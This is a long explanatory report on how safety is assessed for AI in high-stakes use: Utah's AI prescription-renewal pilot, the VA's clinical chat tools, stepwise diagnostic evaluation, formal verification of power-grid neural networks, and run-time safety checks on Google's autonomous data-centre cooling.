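Doctors thought that 258 of the 1,000 cases needed more than a routine renewal. The software had escalated 193 of them, a sensitivity of about 75%, which is less reassuring than 91% agreement. Without a doctor's review, the other 65 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy.

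Some of the 65 may have been safe. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. If that is right, the 65 would fall to about 22 and the sensitivity would rise to about 90%. The State of Utah reported in a slide presentation that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may come from ordinary differences between doctors.

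These results have other limits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent review. The doctors also relied on information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask an important question, both the software and the doctors might wrongly approve a renewal.

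About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

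According to the status page, an outside team also tested the system's security by trying to make it misbehave, and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### The doctors' objections and the state's replies

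In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, a patient may stay on poor treatment for years.

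The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself. The reply reasonably defends stage 1, but most of the dispute is about what happens when doctors no longer approve each renewal. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objected in May that staged designs turn human review from a continuous check into an episodic one. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

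The state makes a stronger argument when it compares the pilot with what patients get now. It points out in its memo that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, and that doctors' offices often approve refills in batches with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Estimates link missed medication to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so a slow renewal can also do harm.

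The memo concedes, however, that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency doctors is limited. Those professionals can see or talk to the patient, and often have other information to make up for a missing record. Missing history matters most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews. The patient's regular doctor may not hear of the renewal. Doctronic's chief executive told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although it sends the refill to Surescripts.

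In May the Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record, or to set up a free video appointment first. It decided against this because many patients would lose access. Instead it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two and record the reason if they decline.

The memo also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
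- Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the software should ask about signs of bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a doctor, and patients should see one at about day 90.
- The software should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids.
- Patients on chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

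The state later reported that it had removed one drug from the list and clarified the process for certain others. Its experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The Office says public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns about these drugs, which suggests that it would have been worth consulting the boards earlier.

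### Liability, reporting and the power to stop

Under the agreement, the licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also will not take action against doctors who rely on the software and put their names on renewals without direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Becker's.

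Doctronic's terms of service, however, asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office asked the company to remove the first clause and to exempt renewals under the pilot from the limit. The state has since listed updated terms among its improvements. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, highlights the state's promise not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct. TechTarget reports that she also finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries, and warns of scope creep, in which a company expands an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Yesil gives a possible example from the wider programme, where another company is moving into first-time prescriptions for acne.

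Doctronic reports to the Office every month on how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any harm to patients that it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell Doctronic.

The Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which gives it more power than most outside checkers have. The arrangement is weaker on independence, because the company being tested also employs or contracts the doctors who review its software. Money may add to the pressure to end full review. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which would pay for about a minute and a half of review if a doctor's time cost a hypothetical $150 an hour.

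Federal regulators have not intervened so far. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to.

### Chat tools in the veterans' hospitals

VA staff can use two chat tools with patients' health information, VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in notes or a transcript with an instruction (a prompt), and the tool might draft a medical record entry or summarise the patient's care. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog required to be independent, began examining this use on October 14, 2025. Investigators finished their analysis on February 5, 2026, after losing more than three weeks to a government shutdown.

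VA OIG considered a potential danger to patients serious enough to report before it had finished its review. It warned the department in January, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

Nobody at VA could say how widely clinicians were using the tools. One internal discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, but that number includes people with no clinical role. A better indication is an app in which staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA did not select or test the prompts, although their wording affects how often a tool makes mistakes. The inspector general cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation.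 In that study, 44% of the hallucinations were rated major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

VA also had no good way to learn about mistakes. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and investigators who searched it for mentions of AI found none. But the reporting form had no category for AI, and VA did not label text that a tool had written, so staff investigating an error in a patient's record might not know that AI had contributed. The lack of reports is therefore not evidence that the tools were safe. The rule of three does not help either, because VA did not know how many notes the tools had written or how many errors had gone unrecognised.

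VA had handled a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, much more carefully. The tool, which it is piloting, drafts the clinical note from the audio of a patient's visit.

| | Chat tools | Ambient AI Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Main clinical use | Drafting notes and summaries from text | Drafting notes from a live conversation |
| Classed as high-impact | No | Yes |
| Testing before deployment | Not required | Required |
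| Monitoring for errors and harm | No system for it | Continuous |
| Human oversight | Left to each user | Additional oversight and training |
| Feedback from users | No formal route into safety work | Part of the safeguards |

The difference came from how VA classified the tools. Federal policy requires safeguards when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health or safety. VA put the scribe in this category but not the chat tools, even though most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe. The scribe is better governed, but it has not been shown to be safer, because the inspector general did not measure whether its safeguards reduced errors.

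VA's leaders told investigators that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. They had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they thought impractical. One cited guidance to keep bureaucracy to a minimum and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House budget office had told agencies to remove needless barriers to AI, but in the same memo it required precautions in proportion to the risk.

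The search engine comparison is poor, as the inspector general says, because a search engine links to existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. A doctor can open a linked page to check where a claim came from, but checking a summary for omissions means rereading the whole record, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

The leaders' argument for moving quickly is stronger than their comparison. VA bars staff from using public AI services with sensitive data, according to Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025). Approved tools give staff a lawful alternative. Testing a general-purpose tool for every possible use would also be hard, but VA could have tested a few standard prompts for the most common job, writing notes. The inspector general's team did something similar when it used evaluated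 prompts in Copilot Chat to go through its evidence and then checked the output against the original documents.

VA's patient safety centre might have raised these problems earlier. Its AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health. In 2025 the centre asked for an AI category in the reporting system, which VA shares with the military, but no decision followed. After the January warning, VA gave the centre a seat on an AI assessment committee, and the centre began planning the new category and a campaign to encourage reporting.

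The inspector general can publish findings and follow them up, but cannot switch the tools off. The June report made three recommendations:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chat tools VA permits, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chat tools.
3. Bring AI into the existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report incidents.

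VA agreed with the second and third recommendations and accepted the first "in principle". It promised guidance on testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and penalties for misuse. It aims to carry out all three recommendations by April 2027, 18 months after the review began, and clinicians can keep using the tools in the meantime. The investigators documented no case of a chat tool harming a patient, which makes the delay easier to defend, but VA had few ways to find such cases.

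### Rating every decision on the way to a diagnosis

Even a hospital that tests generative AI properly may not test how well it makes decisions with incomplete information. Many evaluations give a system a complete case and ask for the diagnosis, but patients need decisions before all the facts are known. A system can recommend sending a patient with a heart attack home on the first day and still reach the right diagnosis on the third.

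*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinTraj, a method for finding such mistakes. It replays a patient's case in stages. At each stage the AI system is given only its own earlier decisions and the test results and other objective facts available by then, not what the treating doctors thought or ordered. The system has to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next, and at the last stage give a final diagnosis.

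Raters then score each decision for validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scores are separate because an unjustified test may be harmless, while a defensible treatment may be risky. A decision takes the lowest validity score and the highest harm score of any of its parts, so a good treatment plan cannot make up for a dangerous discharge. A decision with a harm score of 2 or more counts as "potentially unsafe". A language model scores every decision, and clinicians independently score a sample to correct the model's rates.

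The researchers used 300 cases with 1,298 decision points. They ran seven AI systems on the Chinese hospital's cases and four on the other two sets.

| Source | Cases | Potentially unsafe decision on the way to an acceptable diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 55.2% |
| US cardiology admissions (MIMIC-IV) | 96 | 76.2% |
| Case descriptions from several specialties (ASCENT) | 108 | 39.6% |

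In most of the failures in the Chinese cases, the system omitted an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early. The systems that diagnosed most accurately did not always make the safest decisions.

These percentages are higher than the error rate per decision because a system can fail at any of several decisions in a case. The Chinese cases had nearly five decision points each. If errors were independent, 55% of cases would correspond to about one unsafe decision in five before the final stage, which is still far too many for a system that acts without review.

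ClinTraj also tests how systems respond to correction. The researchers continued each case from the system's first error, using different kinds of feedback. In one version they only told the system to reconsider. In another they explained the problem, the right action and the reason. On 150 errors that physicians had rated, explanations fixed 73.6%, while instructions to reconsider fixed 24.8%. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. This may be because a detailed correction leads the system to change more of its plan, which creates more chances for a new mistake.

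The 73.6% figure also applies only when a reviewer has spotted the error and knows the answer. If reviewers caught 60% of errors and explained each one this well, they would fix only 44% of all errors. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record, so catching 60% may be optimistic.

The results have important limits. The ratings describe potential harm, since no patient received the AI's treatment. Raters knew the documented diagnosis, which can make an earlier mistake look more obvious than it was. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but that may not fully remove the bias. The language model and the clinicians also disagreed more about harm than about anything else, so the clinicians' sample is essential. A replay cannot return the result of a test that the doctors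 never ordered, so a system that requests a different test may look worse than it would in practice.

Two-thirds of the cases came from cardiology, and the three percentages are not directly comparable. The strongest general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran only on the Chinese cases, partly because of restrictions on the American data. The 76.2% therefore comes from smaller models and may be a poor guide to how the best ones perform. A buyer would also want to know how often the treating doctors' own decisions would be rated potentially unsafe on the same scale.

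An audit like this needs a record of the information the system had and what it recommended at each step. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point, so Utah's independent evaluators could apply the two scores to a patient's whole series of renewals, including those where the software's recommendation matched the doctor's. VA could not do the same for past notes until it could identify which ones its chat tools generated.

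## Mathematical proof of how a neural network for power grids behaves

Most of the evidence about medical software in the earlier cases came from counting errors in samples of patients. Some neural networks for power grids can be formally verified because they are small and engineers can write the safety limits as numbers. Such a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers, many of them at the Technical University of Denmark, have produced these proofs since 2019. They work on standard test grids rather than live ones, and they can publish a bad result but cannot stop an operator from using a network.

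### A slow calculation and its fast substitute

A grid operator has to decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading a line, exceeding a generator's capacity or pushing a voltage outside its permitted range. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow.

The full version of optimal power flow uses the equations of alternating current (AC), in which power depends on products of voltages. These products make the problem hard because a solver can stop at an answer that is better than any nearby one but not the best overall. Engineers therefore often use a simplified version called DC optimal power flow. Despite its name, it still describes an AC grid, but it holds voltages fixed and ignores losses, which makes every equation linear.

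Wind, sunshine and demand are uncertain, so operators want to solve the problem for many possible situations in close to real time. They also want to check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line (N-1 security), which adds a calculation for each line. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the answers much faster. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) timed both methods in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, using a test grid with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. Conventional software took 0.22 seconds to judge whether an operating point was safe, while the network took 0.00007 seconds, making it about 3,000 times faster.

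Developers usually test such a network on examples kept out of its training. If it breaks no limits in 5,000 random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.06%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a network that chose new settings every five minutes could still break a limit about 63 times a year, and the test does not show by how much.

Larger samples help less than one might expect, because the worst inputs tend to combine many extreme values. One standard test grid has 118 buses and 99 loads. If each load could only be high or low, there would be about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations. At 0.00007 seconds each, a network would need more than a billion billion years to evaluate them all.

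### How a unit becomes a set of constraints

The networks in this work consist of ReLU (rectified linear) units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. Its output, y, is max(0, z), the larger of zero and z. A unit is "off" when it outputs zero and "on" when it outputs z.

This bend at zero is the only thing that stops the network from being a plain linear formula. To remove it, let L and U be the lowest and highest values that z can take over the input range, with L below zero and U above it. Then add a variable r that can only be 0 or 1, and require that

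- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U × r
- y ≤ z − L × (1 − r)

If r is 0, the third line requires y ≤ 0 and the first requires y ≥ 0, so y = 0. If r is 1, the fourth line requires y ≤ z and the second requires y ≥ z, so y = z. The four constraints are all linear, and together they reproduce the unit exactly.

An engineer writes these constraints for every unit, states the range of each input, and uses a solver to find the input that causes the largest violation of a limit. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem type with good commercial solvers. The solver first lets each r take any value from 0 to 1, which quickly gives an upper bound on the violation. If the bound is too loose, it bounds the violation separately with one unit fixed off and with it fixed on. It discards any case whose bound is below a violation it has already found. When no cases remain, the largest violation found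 is the exact maximum.

A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁴⁵. The method works only because the solver can usually discard nearly all of these patterns in large groups, though it isn't guaranteed to.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

An example network has one input and two units. The input x is demand, scaled so that 0 is the lowest expected level and 1 the highest. The output g is a generator's setting as a share of its capacity, and the limit on g is 0.95.

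- h1 = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h2 = max(0, 1 − 2x)
- g = 0.5 + 0.4h1 + 0.2h2

The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. As x goes from 0 to 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x stay between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 are each at most 1. That gives g ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1. This bound is above the limit, so it does not show whether the network is safe. The output g cannot actually reach 1.1, because h1 reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h2 reaches 1 only when x = 0.

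Now split the range at x = 0.5, where both units switch.

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | g | Largest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 2x | 0.7 − 0.4x | 0.7, at x = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.8x | 0.9, at x = 1 |

The true maximum is 0.9, so the limit holds for every x from 0 to 1, with 0.05 to spare. Testing individual points could not have proved this on its own, because x takes infinitely many values.

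### Guarantees for "safe" and "unsafe"

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to networks that label operating points as safe or unsafe. To make the searches manageable, they pruned the networks, setting 80% of the weights to zero and retraining the rest.

| Test grid and equations | Hidden units | Test accuracy | Unsafe points labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, DC | 3 layers of 50 | 97.8% | 15 of 1,174 |
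| 162 buses, DC | 4 layers of 100 | 99.4% | 11 of 1,493 |
| 14 buses, AC, with a stability test | 3 layers of 50 | 99.8% | 0 of 1,485 |
| 162 buses, AC, with uncertain supply and demand | 3 layers of 100 | 90.5% | 609 of 13,944 |

The accuracy for the 14-bus grid is less impressive than it looks, because a network that labelled every test point unsafe would have scored 99.0%.

The solver had to find how far the inputs can move from a given point before the label changes. On the 162-bus DC grid, the starting point was zero generation, which cannot meet demand. The proof showed that the network labels every point unsafe until some input has moved by 65.2% of its range. The true distance to the nearest safe point was 66.2%, so this part of the network's boundary between safe and unsafe was almost correct.

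Pruning the neural network cut the time for one proof on the 9-bus grid from 473 seconds to 2.1 seconds. On the 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer for the full network in 50 minutes, but found one for the pruned network in 22 seconds. Pruning lowered accuracy on the 9-bus grid by half a percentage point.

These proofs guarantee which label the network will give, but not that the label is correct. Around the point of lowest generation and load on the 9-bus grid, the region that the pruned network provably classifies as safe was slightly larger than the truly safe region. An engineer can discover this discrepancy only by also running the conventional calculation.

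When a proof fails, the solver produces the input that changes the label. On the 162-bus AC grid, changing the inputs by at most 0.1% of their range could cause a wrong label in 4.2% of test cases, in addition to the 9.5% that the network already labelled wrongly. On the 9-bus grid, retraining the network on 1,152 such inputs collected from the training data reduced its errors on unseen cases from 2.2% to 0.5%.

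### How badly a network can break a limit

A network that chooses generator settings needs a different guarantee. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest constraint violation each of their networks could cause on DC test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The networks had three layers of 50 units, again with 80% of the weights set to zero. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

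For comparison, they recorded the worst violation in 100,000 sampled load patterns, including those used for training. The table gives averages over five networks per grid, in megawatts (MW).

| Buses | Maximum total load | Generator limit: worst sample | Generator limit: calculated worst case | Line limit: worst sample | Line limit: calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 6,254 | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
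| 57 | 1,251 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228 | 1,563 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

On the 118-bus grid, a tester who saw only the samples would have thought that the network could overload a line by at most 16 MW, but the calculated maximum was 33 times higher. On the 57-bus grid, the search proved that no load pattern in the range can overload a line. In most of the other cases, it gave precise evidence that the network should not run the grid alone.

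Many of the worst generator violations occurred at the slack bus, where one generator makes up any difference between total supply and demand. Small errors in the settings of many other generators can add up there, so this one machine can have a very large violation even when the average error is below 1%.

The worst cases may be too pessimistic because the search allows one suburb to be at its minimum demand while the next is at its maximum, which may never happen. The method accepts any linear restriction on the loads, so an operator who knows which combinations are impossible could exclude them and get a lower figure.

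The worst-case figures may also be too low. To speed up the search, Venzke and colleagues fixed more than half of the neural network's units as permanently on or off because those units had never switched in any of the 100,000 samples. Such a unit might still switch at some untested extreme. Unless a separate calculation rules that out, the search skips any inputs that would switch it, and the true worst case could be higher.

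On a laptop, the solver took an average of 3.4 minutes to tighten the bounds on the units and 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations. Finding how far the cost of the network's answer could exceed the lowest possible cost was harder, because the solver also had to represent the optimal answer. This took 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid, and the solver had not finished after three hours for the two largest grids.

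The worst cases lay at the edges of the input range. When the researchers narrowed the range from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92%, all the worst-case figures for three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original values. This suggests that a developer can reduce these figures by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use.

### Faster bounds, larger grids and alternating current

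Later work aimed to reduce the computation needed for the search and to improve the networks themselves. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, lowered the worst-case violations by building the grid's equations into training. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) combined the checks on many limits into one, and *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) targeted larger grids with exact methods. But exact searches still scale poorly to large networks (*E-Globe*, 2026), and the AC equations add products of variables that a linear solver can't handle directly.

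The main alternative is to bound each unit's output above and below with straight lines. In the hand-worked example, the line y = x lies on or above h1 for x from 0 to 1, and y = 1 − x lies on or above h2. Substituting them gives g ≤ 0.5 + 0.4x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.7 + 0.2x, which is at most 0.9. This proves the limit without any splitting, because the lines capture the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be large at once. In a bigger network, the gaps between the lines and the units' actual outputs accumulate, and the bound may be too loose to show whether the limit holds.

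A program called α,β-CROWN then splits the input range or the states of the units and bounds each part again. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It came first among 13 tools in the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest's problems include AC optimal power flow, with checks on power balance, line flows, generator output and voltage.

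Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the program on AC test grids with 57 to 793 buses and tried two network designs. A "power" network predicts the generator settings, and a conventional solver works out the rest of the grid's state. This was 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and the rest follows by algebra. This was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

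The designs also differ in what researchers can prove about them. The verifier can bound every voltage, line flow and generator output for the voltage network. It cannot verify line flows for the power network, because it cannot trace bounds through the repeated steps of the conventional solver. That design overloaded lines on the 300-bus grid even in ordinary tests.

Giraud and colleagues also added the straight-line bounds to the training of some networks, so that training penalised a large possible violation even when no training example contained one. The figures below give the voltage networks' largest violations of generators' active power limits in per unit (pu), a multiple of a reference value. For power on such grids, 1 pu is normally 100 MW.

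| Buses | Worst of 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst of 5,000 tests, worst-case training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The proven bounds fell sharply, but the worst test results hardly changed, and on the two smaller grids they got worse. A bound of 3,820 pu would be 382,000 MW on a grid with a load of 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures largely to loose bounds and to searches that ran out of time. Worst-case training may therefore have made the networks easier to verify more than it made them safer. Easier verification is still useful, because an operator can act only on a proven bound.

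Their abstract states that they verified all operational constraints, which means that they obtained a bound for each type of limit, but the networks may still exceed the limits. For the voltage networks, they proved complete compliance only for line flows on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the proven voltage violation fell from 53 pu to 0.35 pu, but that is still 35% of the nominal voltage, and operators normally allow a deviation of only 5–10%. Generator settings are less of a problem because simple software can cut them back to the limit before use, but nobody can set line flows or most voltages directly.

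*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) favours designs that add a repair step to the network, so that its settings are within the limits by construction. If the repair works for every input, less remains to be proved later.

In the Danish studies, the same people trained and verified the networks. This matters less than it does for a statistical test, because anyone with the weights and the stated limits can repeat the search, and Giraud and colleagues have published their code. A claimed violation can be checked by running the network once on the input in question, but a claimed proof is harder to check because the verifier is complicated software that may contain bugs. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

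### What a proof leaves out

The small example shows that a proof can be valid even when the generator setting is dangerous. Its specification requires g to stay at or below 0.95. If hot weather lowers the generator's safe maximum to 0.85, the proof is still valid, but the network exceeds that maximum whenever x is above about 0.94. A specification can also omit a requirement. Giraud and colleagues proved nothing about whether each load receives the power it needs. In tests of the 793-bus voltage network, supply and demand at individual loads differed by an average of about 15% after worst-case training and about 10% after ordinary training.

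A faulty sensor causes a different problem. Suppose demand is at its maximum, x = 1, but the sensor reports 0.6. The network sets g to 0.58 instead of 0.9. This is within the proven limit but leaves the grid short of power. The proof covers every sensor reading between 0 and 1, but it can't establish that the reading is correct.

The proof does not apply outside the stated range. At x = 1.2 the example's output is 1.06, well over the limit. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the optimal power flow problem then often has no solution and the operator has to cut off some customers. A bad setting could also do the most harm under those conditions. A simple run-time check can detect an input outside the range, but someone still has to decide how to operate the grid when that happens.

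The equations can also differ from the real grid. The certificate for the 57-bus grid rules out line overloads under the DC approximation, which ignores reactive power (the part of AC power that flows back and forth without doing useful work), even though it also takes up line capacity. The 2020 work also assumed that every line is always in service. Repeating its average 4.8 minutes of computation for the loss of each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus grid would take about 15 hours, and doing so for every pair of lines would take about 57 days. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) develops certified bounds for a neural network that covers line outages, and *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) extends verification to decisions about switching lines.

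Many proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 contest therefore no longer counts a violation against another tool's proof if it exists only within a rounding tolerance. A margin like the 0.05 in the example is far larger than any likely rounding error, but a network that passes by a millionth deserves less trust.

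### Whether the proof is worth the computing time

Proving the safety labels takes little computing time. The proof for the 162-bus grid takes 22 seconds, as long as 100 conventional assessments at 0.22 seconds each, a time measured on the much smaller 14-bus grid. An operator who screens thousands of situations a day would recover that time almost immediately, though each proof covers only one region of inputs.

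AC optimal power flow takes more computing time, mostly because of training. Worst-case training of the 793-bus voltage network took 28.3 hours, compared with 19.9 hours for ordinary training. Each search for a worst violation was limited to 300 seconds. If one search for each of the four types of limit takes the full time, the proof takes 20 minutes. Together, the extra training and the proof then add about 8.8 hours, enough time for 31,600 conventional solutions if each takes one second.

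An operator who needs one solution every five minutes would take 110 days to recover those hours, but one who checks 1,000 possible situations every five minutes would take less than three hours. The case for a verified network is therefore much stronger for screening many situations than for choosing a single setting.

Total hours also understate the benefit, because the proof runs before the network goes into use, when there is time to spare, and the network saves time when an operator may have only minutes to act. But this only helps if the grid stays the same for long enough. If maintenance changes the layout every day and each layout needs a new network, 28 hours of training is too slow, even if the proof is quick.

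## AI in energy control: automatic limits, human operators and regulators

A company that has no formal proof of how its neural network behaves can still check each output before equipment acts on it. Google relies on such run-time checks in several of its data centres, where an AI system has controlled the cooling since 2017 without a person approving each action. AI in the control rooms of electricity grids and nuclear plants, where a mistake can harm far more people, still mostly gives advice.

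### One action through the checks

When Google's system began in 2016, it recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The later system chooses new settings every five minutes. If a person needed five minutes to approve each choice, every data centre would need someone approving settings around the clock.

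*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that acts on its own, which Google built with its sister company DeepMind. Suppose that on a cold night the system evaluates making the cooling water colder than usual, which one operator says it learned to do in winter.

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of actions.
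2. The system estimates its confidence in each action and drops those with low confidence. If its training data included few nights this cold, it might drop the colder water here.
3. It compares the remaining actions with limits that the operators have set, such as a minimum water temperature (6°C, say). It picks the permitted combination that should use the least energy.
4. The instruction goes from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits. Only then does the equipment change its settings.
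5. Monitoring continues afterwards. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the controls switch automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control whenever they like, and conventional on-site rules take over. The handover is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

The confidence estimate is the least independent of these checks because it comes from the AI itself, and a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence in conditions that were not in its training data. The local check would stop a forbidden instruction whatever its cause, including a fault in the cloud. But like a formal proof, it covers only the limits that someone has written down, so water at 3°C would pass if neither list had a minimum temperature.

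### What the limits cost in savings

When autonomous control began, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, the saving was around 30%. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

The earlier version, in which people made the decisions, saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao say they deliberately gave up some savings by keeping the autonomous system within a narrower operating range for safety, and that they planned to widen the range later.

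The difference of 10 percentage points is not a reliable measure of the savings lost to the tighter limits, because the two figures may come from different buildings and periods, and the autonomous system was still improving. A fair measurement would require running the same system at the same site with narrow and wide limits, and Gamble and Gao do not report such a test.

All of these figures come from the company itself. The improvement is a trailing twelve-month average, although the autonomous system had run for less than a year. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they calculated it, nor do they report how often each check blocked an action, how often operators took over or whether any temperature exceeded its limit.

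Even a record without violations would be weaker evidence of safety than the number of actions suggests. In nine months, one data centre would receive about 79,000 sets of actions, one every five minutes. If none caused a violation, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.004%. That bound is much too optimistic, because the rule requires independent trials and conditions barely change in five minutes. The nine months also included only part of one summer, when cooling is hardest.

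Google builds the AI, sets the limits and employs the people who can switch it off. Having one company do all three is easier to accept in a data centre than in a hospital, because Google also bears much of the loss if its servers overheat.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Google's arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the equipment because it performs better, with a simple controller that engineers can verify by ordinary methods as a backup. A decision module monitors the equipment and switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still return the equipment to a safe state.

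The handover to the simple controller has to happen before a limit is broken, because equipment takes time to respond. At each check, the decision module must determine whether the simple controller could still prevent a violation if the handover waited until the next check.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the general approach the "dependability" perspective. In its pure form, the safety argument rests entirely on the guards around the AI and does not assume that the AI is reliable. The opposite approach, which they call "trustworthiness", is to show that the AI itself is reliable. They expect practical systems to combine the two, with some guards that use AI and simpler guards behind them. The pure form lets engineers retrain the AI without redoing the whole safety argument, whereas retraining a diagnostic device reopens the question of whether it works.

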